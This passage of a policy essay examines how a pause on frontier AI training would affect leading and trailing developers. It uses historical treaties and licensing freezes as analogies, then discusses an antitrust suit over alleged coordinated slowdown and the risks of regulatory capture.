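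A $10 price would fall to $2 after a year on the slowest of these estimates and to 20 cents on Epoch's median. Either rate would be fast enough to matter during a long pause. But all three estimates come from years of open competition, when companies kept releasing new models and older levels of performance became cheap. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better methods by looking only at open models, whose prices competition already keeps close to cost, and adjusting for cheaper hardware. Their estimate was a fall of about 3-fold a year.

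The slower figure is a better guide to a training ban. A's costs would still fall as its engineers made the existing model cheaper to run, but without a rival at the same level, A could keep much of the saving. If its cost fell from $3 to $1 while its price stayed at $10, its profit would rise from $7 to $9. Older and open-weight models would limit what A could charge for easy work, but customers who needed the best model would have no alternative.

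### Whether newcomers may reach the same level

Television shows how much this difference matters, because the commission treated newcomers differently from city to city. Denver had no station until 18 July 1952. Within two years it had four, all on VHF channels, so each could reach the same viewers. In Providence, Rhode Island, a newcomer that carried ABC, CBS and DuMont programmes had to use a UHF channel. It opened in April 1954, lost about $11,000 a month and closed in July 1955. The channels do not explain everything, because Denver's stations also had no local rival that had started years earlier.

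An AI pause could produce either result. A ceiling at the leader's level would put followers in the position of the Denver stations, except that they would face an established rival. A training ban would keep followers out for as long as it lasted, as the 1948 freeze kept out WWL. A limit on computation well below what the leader has already used, such as the 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty, would let followers in on terms closer to those in Providence, because their models would be worse than the one customers could already buy.

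A trailing company that is allowed to reach the leader's level also needs the chips to get there. Suppose a government combined a capability ceiling with a halt on new data centres and, like New York, exempted projects whose applications were already complete. If A's sites had their permits and B's did not, B would be allowed to match A's model but might not have the data centres to train one as capable.

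## Whether latecomers to past treaties got what they were promised

The FCC could freeze television licences without WWL's consent, but states can refuse to sign a treaty, so governments that want others to accept a freeze usually have to offer them something. Past agreements on battleships, nuclear weapons, seabed mining and the ozone layer show what leading states offered latecomers and how much of it they delivered.

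### Battleships by ratio

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to end a race to build battleships. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. These three could keep the ships on an agreed list but had to dispose of all others, "built or building", according to the copy of the treaty at the National Library of New Zealand. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start a new capital ship for ten years.

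The cut-off led to a dispute over whether the Japanese battleship Mutsu was finished. The Americans considered it incomplete and wanted Japan to scrap it. Japan insisted that it was finished and kept it. In exchange, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

When the talks began, Japan had 55% as many capital ships as the United States but only 18% of its GDP, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. The treaty's 60% ratio therefore gave Japan slightly more than its existing share, and much more than it could expect from a long race. If the fleets had ended up in proportion to the economies, Japan would have had about 95,000 tons to the United States' 525,000. Japan would probably have done better than that, because it was willing to spend more of its income on ships, but it could not have held 60% for long. Katō Tomosaburō,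 the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, saw that limits on Japan's fleet would also force the Americans to shrink theirs, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

His chief naval aide, Katō Kanji, drew the opposite conclusion from America's industrial power. He thought war was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible, and he wanted Japan to have 70% of America's tonnage. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. The Americans would have 1.43 times Japan's tonnage at a 70% ratio and 1.67 times at 60%.

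To persuade Japan to accept a limit of 60% of their capital ship tonnage in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. They kept that promise for as long as the treaty lasted, and they scrapped the ships they had agreed to scrap.

Japan still withdrew from the first treaty. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt on replacing capital ships to 1936 and also limited cruisers, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows. Many Japanese officers considered it a second humiliation. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it, and over the next few years the navy forced out many officers who had supported the treaties. Japan also invaded Manchuria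 in 1931, and its leaders no longer wanted limits designed for a peaceful Pacific. They demanded the same upper limit for all three navies. When Britain and the United States refused, Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the first treaty ended on 31 December 1936.

The remaining powers had prepared for this. Their 1936 treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any Washington signatory failed to agree to it by April 1937, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand. Japan did not agree and started building battleships with 18-inch guns. But Katō Tomosaburō had been right that Japan had no hope of matching American shipbuilding. In 1940 Congress authorised an expansion of the American fleet by about 70%.

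The leading powers made Japan good promises and kept them. But the treaty gave Japan no way to earn a higher ratio, so an officer who wanted equality could get it only if Japan withdrew.

### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and restricted nuclear weapons to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so, including China, which did it little more than two years before the cutoff. All other members promised never to acquire such weapons.

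In return, they received two main promises, both in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Article IV promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it specifies no year and no number of warheads.

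The nuclear states partly kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first promise, to share peaceful nuclear technology. South Korea had no nuclear power station when it ratified the treaty in 1975, and it now exports reactors. But suppliers have restricted the two technologies that can also make material for bombs, enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. They tightened these controls after India tested a device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Although India had never joined the treaty, the supplier countries exempted it from their rules in 2008, which gave it access to nuclear trade while it kept its weapons.

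The record on disarmament is harder to judge. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 there were 12,187, according to The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* (2026). But the reduction came mostly from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow, the last of which expired in February 2026. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks arms, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states were still modernising their weapons in 2025.

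Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years. The May 2026 review ended without agreement, as had those of 2015 and 2022. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the immediate failure to a dispute over Iran, and the lack of new disarmament steps in the draft to the five recognised nuclear states. An early draft said that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean the five could keep their weapons indefinitely. The final draft left that out, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

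That sentence dates from 1995, when the non-nuclear states had their best chance to bargain. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, so members had to decide that year whether to extend it. According to *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry 1998), Indonesia and eleven co-sponsors wanted to renew it for 25 years at a time, which would have let the non-nuclear states withhold their consent again in 2020. Members instead extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. In return, the nuclear states agreed to principles that called for a ban on nuclear tests "no later than 1996", a ban on producing material for bombs as soon as possible, and steady efforts to reduce arsenals.

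Four days after the conference closed, China tested a bomb. It tested three more over the next 14 months, and France tested six. Both then stopped testing, having collected their data before the ban. The UN General Assembly adopted the test ban in September 1996, within the deadline, but three decades later there was still no treaty on bomb material.

### India refuses the test ban

India first proposed a halt to nuclear tests in 1954 and welcomed the negotiations when they began 40 years later, but in 1996 it voted against the resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. By then the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, while India had carried out one.

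India argued that the nuclear states could go on improving their weapons without test explosions. The treaty bans nuclear explosions but allows computer simulation and subcritical tests, in which conventional explosives compress nuclear material without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. Both methods are far more useful to a state that can compare the results with data from past explosions. Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador to the talks in Geneva, said they would lead to a "fourth generation of nuclear weapons". Her government wanted negotiators to drop the word "explosion" so that the ban would cover simulations too, according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) records that Iran also complained that the draft allowed simulations and subcritical tests.

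John Holum, who ran the American arms control agency, replied that maintaining old designs was "a far cry from the confident development of new ones". He said the ban would stop several new types of weapon, such as X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions. Inspectors would also have struggled to detect a forbidden simulation, so India's wider ban would have sacrificed some of the verifiability it had requested in 1993.

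Washington also doubted India's motives. The US disarmament ambassador called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996). A participant's later account, NIAS's *India and the CTBT negotiations*, gives this some support by saying that India had clearly already decided to build weapons. But India could have wanted a bomb and still been right about the test data. Mistry agrees that states with such data would lose less from the ban. He adds that it would hardly affect a country content with a crude bomb, which doesn't strictly need testing. The ban was hardest on countries between these two positions, including India.

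During negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, India asked for a commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons within a fixed period, though its UN ambassador said it had not specified a date (the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996)). The nuclear states refused. Negotiators then wrote that the treaty would take effect only when 44 named countries, including India, had ratified it. India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, told them, "You are giving us a veto we do not want", according to Inter Press Service. The veto did not get India any disarmament, and the treaty is still not in force.

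In May 1998 India tested a series of nuclear devices and immediately said it might accept parts of the test ban. That September its prime minister spoke of successfully concluding talks on joining. India still hasn't signed, but having its own test data made a ban much easier to accept.

A similar complaint could arise under an AI training ban. The leading companies would keep their trained models and the records of thousands of experiments, including failed ones from which engineers can learn what not to try. A follower that had never finished a large training run would have nothing comparable to study, so it would have the same reason as India to ask for one more run before signing. The leaders would have the same reason as China and France to hurry their own runs.

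### Mining the seabed

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the deep ocean floor, mostly outside any country's waters. In 1969 the UN General Assembly called on states not to exploit them until an international system for doing so existed. The resolution passed 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. It wasn't binding, and companies from industrial countries kept exploring.

The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 called deep-seabed minerals "the common heritage of mankind" and forbade anyone to mine them without a contract from a new International Seabed Authority. Nobody was mining them commercially yet, so the convention restrained a head start rather than an existing industry. A resolution adopted with the convention gave pioneers some protection by granting priority to qualifying investors that had spent at least $30 million on seabed work, in most cases before 1983.

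The convention promised latecomers sites, money and technology. A company applying to mine had to offer an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Member states would lend the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee loans for the other half. Article 5 of the convention's third annex required mining companies to make their technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy an equivalent on the open market. They had a similar duty to developing countries mining a reserved site. These duties would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

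President Reagan objected to the compulsory transfer of private technology, among other things, and the United States voted against the convention. It didn't sign, and neither did Britain or West Germany. By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect a year later, but almost all came from developing countries. Those countries could create the Enterprise, but they couldn't pay for it and had no mining technology for it to acquire.

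So they renegotiated the terms, and the agreement of July 1994 states that the article on technology transfer "shall not apply". The Enterprise and developing countries must look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that fails, the Authority may ask mining companies and their governments to help, as long as this protects intellectual property. The agreement also cancelled the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. Britain and Germany later joined the convention, but the United States never has. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law.

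No company ever had to hand over its technology, because commercial mining hadn't begun when the duty was dropped in 1994, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The reserved sites remained, and two Pacific island states, Nauru and Tonga, have sponsored exploration on some of them through companies that now belong to a Canadian firm. They have rights to the sites but depend on a foreign company for the means to mine them. A country with permission to train a frontier model but no chips or experienced engineers would be in much the same position.

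### A fund for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first froze and then cut the use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries used most of them. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years, and could increase their use up to that limit in the meantime. This gave them room to catch up, since a family in India could buy its first refrigerator while American manufacturers were redesigning theirs to work without CFCs.

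China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because its text was vague about money and technology. At a 1990 meeting in London, rich countries offered a fund of $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The London amendments also acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the promised finance and technology. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and neither group can outvote the other.

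By June 2026 the fund had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. In 2025 it approved 286 projects worth $138 million (Multilateral Fund, *2025*, 2025). Donors agree a new budget every three years. The latest, agreed in October 2023, was a record $1 billion, according to Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund*. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, reports that the fund will need an estimated $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–2029.

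The latecomers mostly did what they had promised. Developing countries had to stop using CFCs almost entirely by 2010, and nearly all of them did. They are now reducing HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs and that warm the climate. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, examined 122 countries' figures for 2023 or 2024 in a briefing to the fund's committee (EIA (2025)). It found 14 above their baseline, the level at which most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024. Eight of the 14 were above it despite having approved plans for reducing HFCs.

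The worst known breach involved CFC-11, a banned chemical. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of it than it should have, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. China had received money from the fund for years, but some of its factories still cheated, and they were caught mainly through measurements of the air.

Latecomers had more trouble getting the technology they were promised than the money. Indian manufacturers complained that the foreign owners of one substitute refrigerant would sell the know-how only at a very high price or in return for control of a joint venture. The fund could cover a factory's extra costs but couldn't force a chemical company to sell its know-how.

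### Which promises the leaders kept

Judging each promise separately is more informative than judging whole treaties, because the nuclear states, for instance, kept some of their promises but not others.

| Promise | Deadline | What latecomers could withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap battleships and build no new Pacific bases (1922) | Fixed schedule | Their own scrapping | Kept until Japan left |
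| Share peaceful nuclear technology (1968) | None | Little after joining | Kept for reactors, restricted for enrichment |
| Negotiate disarmament (1968) | None | Consent to extending the treaty, until 1995 | Arsenals grew, then shrank; all owners are modernising |
| Agree a test ban (1995) | End of 1996 | Little after the extension | Adopted on time, not in force |
| Agree a ban on bomb material (1995) | None | Little after the extension | No treaty |
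| Transfer seabed technology (1982) | None until mining began | Legal approval to mine | Cancelled in 1994 |
| Pay for replacing CFCs (1990) | New budget every three years | Their own cuts | Paid |

Seven promises are too few to separate one cause from another, and the ozone fund had every advantage at once. The two promises of 1995 come closest to a fair comparison, since the same governments made both in the same document but set a deadline only for the test ban. But the deadline may have mattered less than it seems. Four of the five nuclear states had stopped testing by the end of 1992, although France later resumed, so most of them already wanted a test ban. Pakistan, a latecomer, has blocked negotiations on the other treaty for years because a ban on new bomb material would leave India with its larger stock.

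### Paying first

The ozone fund began work in 1991, and developing countries' first binding limit on CFCs took effect in 1999, so those countries had eight years to see whether the money arrived. Seabed mining companies would have handed over their technology only after mining had begun, and by 1994 the industrial countries had persuaded everyone to drop the transfer requirement.

An AI pause agreement could also pay countries early, but the sums would be very different. Anthropic's stock market listing alone raised about 18 times what the ozone fund has allocated in 35 years. Replacing a refrigerant adds a modest cost for a factory that keeps making refrigerators, whereas a country that gives up frontier AI may be giving up an industry. The ozone fund's budget is therefore a poor guide to how much such a country would need to be paid to agree.

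AI is easier to share than ships or mines because a finished model costs almost nothing to copy. A leader could give followers the weights of its best model on the first day of a training ban. The copy would remain as good as anything the leader was allowed to train while the ban lasted, whereas in a race it would be out of date within a year.

A leader worried about safety would probably offer access to its models but keep the weights, much as the nuclear suppliers shared reactors while restricting enrichment. The follower would again have to rely on the leader's promise.

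### Dates and things to count

A deadline is useful only if everyone can tell whether the leader has met it. Everyone could see whether there was a test-ban treaty by the end of 1996. Battleships are large and take years to build, so rivals could count them fairly easily.

A promise that followers will have "comparable AI by 2029" would be hard to verify. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis quadrupled its measured gap between the best model and the best open-weight one just by changing its tests. A leader could cite one index to claim it had kept its promise, while the follower used another to show that it hadn't. Negotiators would do better to set dates for things they can easily check, such as chthe delivery of chips, the training of engineers, or the end of the ban.

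Chips are probably AI's closest equivalent to capital ships, so a treaty might set a ratio for them. Based on the Institute for Progress's figures, a 5:3 ratio would leave China about two and a half months behind, not counting any gains from copying, compared with about 13 months at the present 16:1.

The United States would be very unlikely to offer that. The 1922 ratio was close to that of the existing fleets, and a chip ratio set the same way would give China about 6% of America's computing power. Katō Tomosaburō's argument would still apply if racing would push China below 6%, as Huawei's falling share suggests it might. Katō Kanji's objection would apply too, and a government that had to defend 6% at home would need a schedule for raising it. A chip ratio would also be a less accurate measure of strength than tonnage was, because better training methods can make up for having fewer chips.

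### Substitutes

Countries could give up CFCs because other chemicals kept food cold just as well. The companies that made CFCs could profit from the replacements, so they had a reason to want latecomers to switch.

Many AI users also have substitutes for a frontier model. A hospital in Ethiopia may do as well with an older model, or with one built to read X-rays. The leading companies would be glad to sell both, so they are likely to keep their promises of access for as long as it is profitable.

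A government that wants AI for military strength has no such substitute, just as a reactor could not replace a bomb. Japan and West Germany joined the NPT anyway, partly because the United States had promised to defend them. An American ally might accept a training ban on similar terms, if the United States used its best models to defend the ally's networks. India had no nuclear ally to defend it, and China would not accept protection from any country ahead of it in AI.

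### Something to withhold

China and India used fairly small amounts of CFCs in 1990, but they had more than a third of the world's people. If they had built their refrigerators with CFCs, they could have cancelled out much of the reduction made by other countries. The technology was old and easy to copy, so the threat to use it was believable, and it lasted for as long as they still had cuts to make.

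The developing countries that ratified the Law of the Sea Convention had a majority but little other power. India had a much stronger legal power, a veto over the test ban, but the nuclear states could accept a treaty that never took effect because they had already stopped testing. Both cases suggest that a vote gives latecomers little leverage unless using it deprives the leading states of something they need.

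Few countries have that kind of power over AI today. China can threaten to keep racing. The Netherlands has no frontier AI laboratory, but an effective pause on chipmaking would need its help because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Ethiopia has nothing similar to offer or withhold.

Copying could change this over time. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a country that can't build a dangerous model in 2026 might be able to in 2032, and the leaders would then need its cooperation. A country that accepts a permanent ban now gives up that future bargaining power, much as the non-nuclear states did in 1995. Indonesia's idea of limited renewals would suit such a country better. If a pause lapsed every two or three years unless followers agreed to renew it, the leaders would have to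 show each time that they had delivered the promised chips and access. But the leaders could also refuse to renew and start training again with their lead intact.

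## Who runs the pause, and what they gain

Somebody has to decide what a pause forbids, check that companies obey it, and announce when it ends. Suppose a pause caps capability at 160, and a trailing company's new model scores 158 on one set of tests and 162 on another. Whoever chooses the tests decides whether that company may keep training. Under the 2026 proposals, leading companies, public regulators and outside evaluators would each hold some of this authority.

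### Four subscribers sue

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The subscribers allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. The subscribers want to represent paying customers nationwide and are asking for three times their losses and an order against the agreement.

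The four plaintiffs say customers paid the same price for a worse product than competition would have produced, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Antitrust plaintiffs usually complain that a price went up. Suppose a $20 monthly subscription buys a model that scores 160 today, and competition would raise the score to 175 within a year, but an agreement holds it to 167. The subscriber would still pay $20 a month, but for a model 8 points weaker than it would have been. The plaintiffs would have to put a dollar value on those 8 points, and they concede that no slowdown has shown up in the products yet.

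Most of the plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement is public. Within about an hour of Amodei's essay, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward. Two days later Altman said AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since July. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they trace the coordination to that month's *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

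These statements endorse an idea but set no rate, date or penalty. Altman's one specific commitment that day was to admit independent evaluators, which does not slow anything by itself. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, confirmed that his company had worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. If the companies agreed in those talks on how fast anyone may improve a model, the case becomes much stronger, but nothing public shows that they did.

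SpaceXAI tried to split off its part of the case and take it to arbitration, but the subscribers opposed the move (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from those against the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December, so a ruling on whether the companies broke the law is probably a long way off.

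### Why slowing down together is different

The subscribers say they do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Antitrust law similarly distinguishes between a company acting alone and companies acting by agreement.

If Company A holds back a model for three months, Company B can release its own on time and take some of A's customers. That risk gives A a reason to wait no longer than it thinks necessary. If A and B promise each other to wait, their customers have no better alternative, so neither company loses business when the delay lasts longer than safety requires. A may still decide to wait because it sees B waiting, and courts do not treat imitation alone as an agreement.

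Good motives are a weak defence for companies that agree to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, ruling that companies could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The subscribers rely on the same principle when they say rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

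### The waiver

Amodei had foreseen the problem, writing that the government did not need to join the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but could start work without waiting for an exemption or a law.

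They could both be right, because "safety" covers both technical warnings and discussions of pace. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to a 2014 statement in which the American antitrust agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. A laboratory that warns its rivals about a trick for getting past safeguards is doing much the same thing. Release dates, spending on training and the pace of development are closer to what antitrust law protects, and a pacing agreement has to cover at least one of them. Laboratories therefore hardly need a waiver just to share warnings, and one that let them agree on pacing could not be very narrow.

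Companies seem to have wanted the second kind. By October they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation before Amodei's essay, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

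Opposition came from both parties. Andrew Ferguson, the Trump-appointed chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that when companies ask for regulations and an exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they were asking for barriers to keep out challengers. Lina Khan, who ran the FTC under President Biden, said existing law covered dangerous products and contained no exemption for AI. Aidan Gomez, another of Cohere's founders, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

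At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "no, no, no" to an exemption, to companies writing the regulations, and to any further collusion (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). He proposed making companies liable for the actions of agents they design recklessly. Each company would then choose its own pace, instead of setting one with its rivals, and pay for its own mistakes. However, a company with $50 billion in revenue can survive losing a lawsuit that would bankrupt a start-up.

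Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern.

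Guidance suits the agencies better than the companies because an agency can withdraw it and it binds only the agency. As Mondaq notes, private plaintiffs could still sue, so guidance might not have prevented the subscribers' case.

With a broad exemption, the leading companies could decide among themselves which models count as frontier and how long to wait between them. A developer that stayed out, such as Mistral, could continue at full speed. But if Congress later copied the leaders' private standards into law, that developer would have to obey rules its competitors had written.

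### How regulation comes to serve an industry

Having a public agency write the rules does not remove this danger. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can serve them. A few companies may each gain millions from a rule that costs each consumer a few cents. The companies therefore hire lobbyists and track every detail of the rule, while most consumers never hear about it. Regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates is called regulatory capture.

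Stigler gave the example of Texas and Louisiana in the 1930s. Both states let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. Road damage could hardly explain the difference. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

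Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the FTC, explained in 1983 why such rules can also have sincere supporters. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. Without the two groups needing to meet, the Baptists supplied a respectable public argument for the laws, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to help the politicians who voted for them.

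A pause on AI could attract both kinds of supporter, and Amodei could be both at once. Looking at the form of a rule is more useful than guessing at his motives. For example, in 1977 Congress effectively required new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. A limit on sulphur emissions alone would have let many of them burn low-sulphur western coal instead. Environmental groups wanted clean air, but the scrubber requirement also protected eastern mines that produced high-sulphur coal.

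A legislator could apply the same test to AI. A small company could find a cheap way to comply with a rule that a model must resist theft, but not with a rule that every developer must copy the leader's security department, even if both rules make the model equally safe.

### Brussels and Sacramento

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require its developer to reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission could in effect impose a release hold in Europe, but it has no obvious way to stop a training run in California.

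The European companies that would gain most from a pause on American models are followers. If the Commission withdrew an Anthropic model, some of its customers would go to Mistral. Followers can also influence regulators. While governments were negotiating the law in 2023, Mistral lobbied for lighter rules on general-purpose models, and France, Germany and Italy argued for them. Stigler's theory therefore implies that regulation favours companies with influence over the government that writes the rules, which are not always the companies with the best models.

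OpenAI and Anthropic both supported California's registry of AI auditors. This suggests that they expect the registry to cost them little, but a company that already pays for audits and finds them useful would also support it. The registry's details matter more, especially who qualifies as an auditor. If auditors must have experience with frontier models, most of those listed will have worked with the leading companies. The auditors would also gain. Stigler's other main example was occupational licensing, which lets members of a profession keep out competitors and charge more.

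Anthropic's draft federal bill contains a similar registry, run by the Department of Commerce, and would give that department very limited power over the companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The disaster would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Commerce would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

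Anthropic had a recent reason to want such limits. Export controls had made two of its models unavailable from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Requiring a judge's approval protects any developer, leading or trailing, from an official who wants to punish it. But an agency that can act only against imminent catastrophe would struggle to run a pause, because a pause has to begin before anyone can prove that a model is about to cause a catastrophe. Amodei's November proposals would let agencies block training earlier.

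The FRONTIER Act, the rival House bill, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. According to Tam, in *United States*, no federal proposal for audits or shutdowns had become law by late November, so the states had moved further. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so the Department of Commerce would gain authority, partly by taking it from state regulators.

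### What regulators gain and risk

A pause would give regulators more to supervise, a good argument for hiring staff, and time to learn. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Under a capability ceiling, a regulator could spend a year learning to test current models, and its rules would still fit when it finished because the leading companies would not have released two better generations in the meantime.

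But the rules might fit current AI systems too closely. If regulators spend a two-year pause writing detailed tests for today's chatbots and coding agents, a small company with a different kind of system may have no way to pass them. The leading companies' designs would then become the standard, even if nobody had lobbied for that.

A regulator can also be blamed for its decisions. If it lifts the pause and a model shuts down a power grid, the public will know who approved the training run. If it extends the pause by a year and a useful medicine arrives late, few patients will connect the delay to the pause. This gives a cautious official a reason to extend it. Under a training ban, each extension would also protect the leading company, just as the overruns of the FCC's licensing freeze protected the television stations already on the air.

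The opposite risk is political interference. Texas regulators stopped and restarted data centre permits at the governor's direction in 2026, and an AI agency whose head the president can fire at will could face similar orders. A company with allies in the White House might then get its training run approved before its rivals did.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of capture in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups through state regulation. Supporters of regulation reply that safety rules have not stopped other industries, since people keep buying aircraft, medicines and cars, which all have to meet strict requirements.

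That reply addresses the fear that regulation would end AI progress, but not Sacks's other complaint, which was about who would profit. An industry can flourish under rules that protect its incumbents. Air travel grew enormously during the decades when the Civil Aeronautics Board kept new major airlines out.

Later events help the supporters' case more. In 1978 Congress began to dismantle the board's control over entry but kept the separate safety requirements, and dozens of new airlines started flying. Newcomers could pay for inspections and trained pilots, but the need for permission to compete had kept them out. Tests that any developer can take resemble the airline safety rules, but a training ban is closer to the board's licences, because a follower cannot get past it by building a safer model.

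### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

The embedded evaluators Amodei describes would have employee-like access, so they would see more than most regulators do. He gave the example of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI laboratories to study their models.

During a release hold, these evaluators might be the only outsiders who know the real gap between the leader and its followers. If companies agreed on a speed limit, each would depend on the evaluators to tell it whether its rivals were complying. Whoever chooses and pays the evaluators would therefore have some influence over every other company in the pause.

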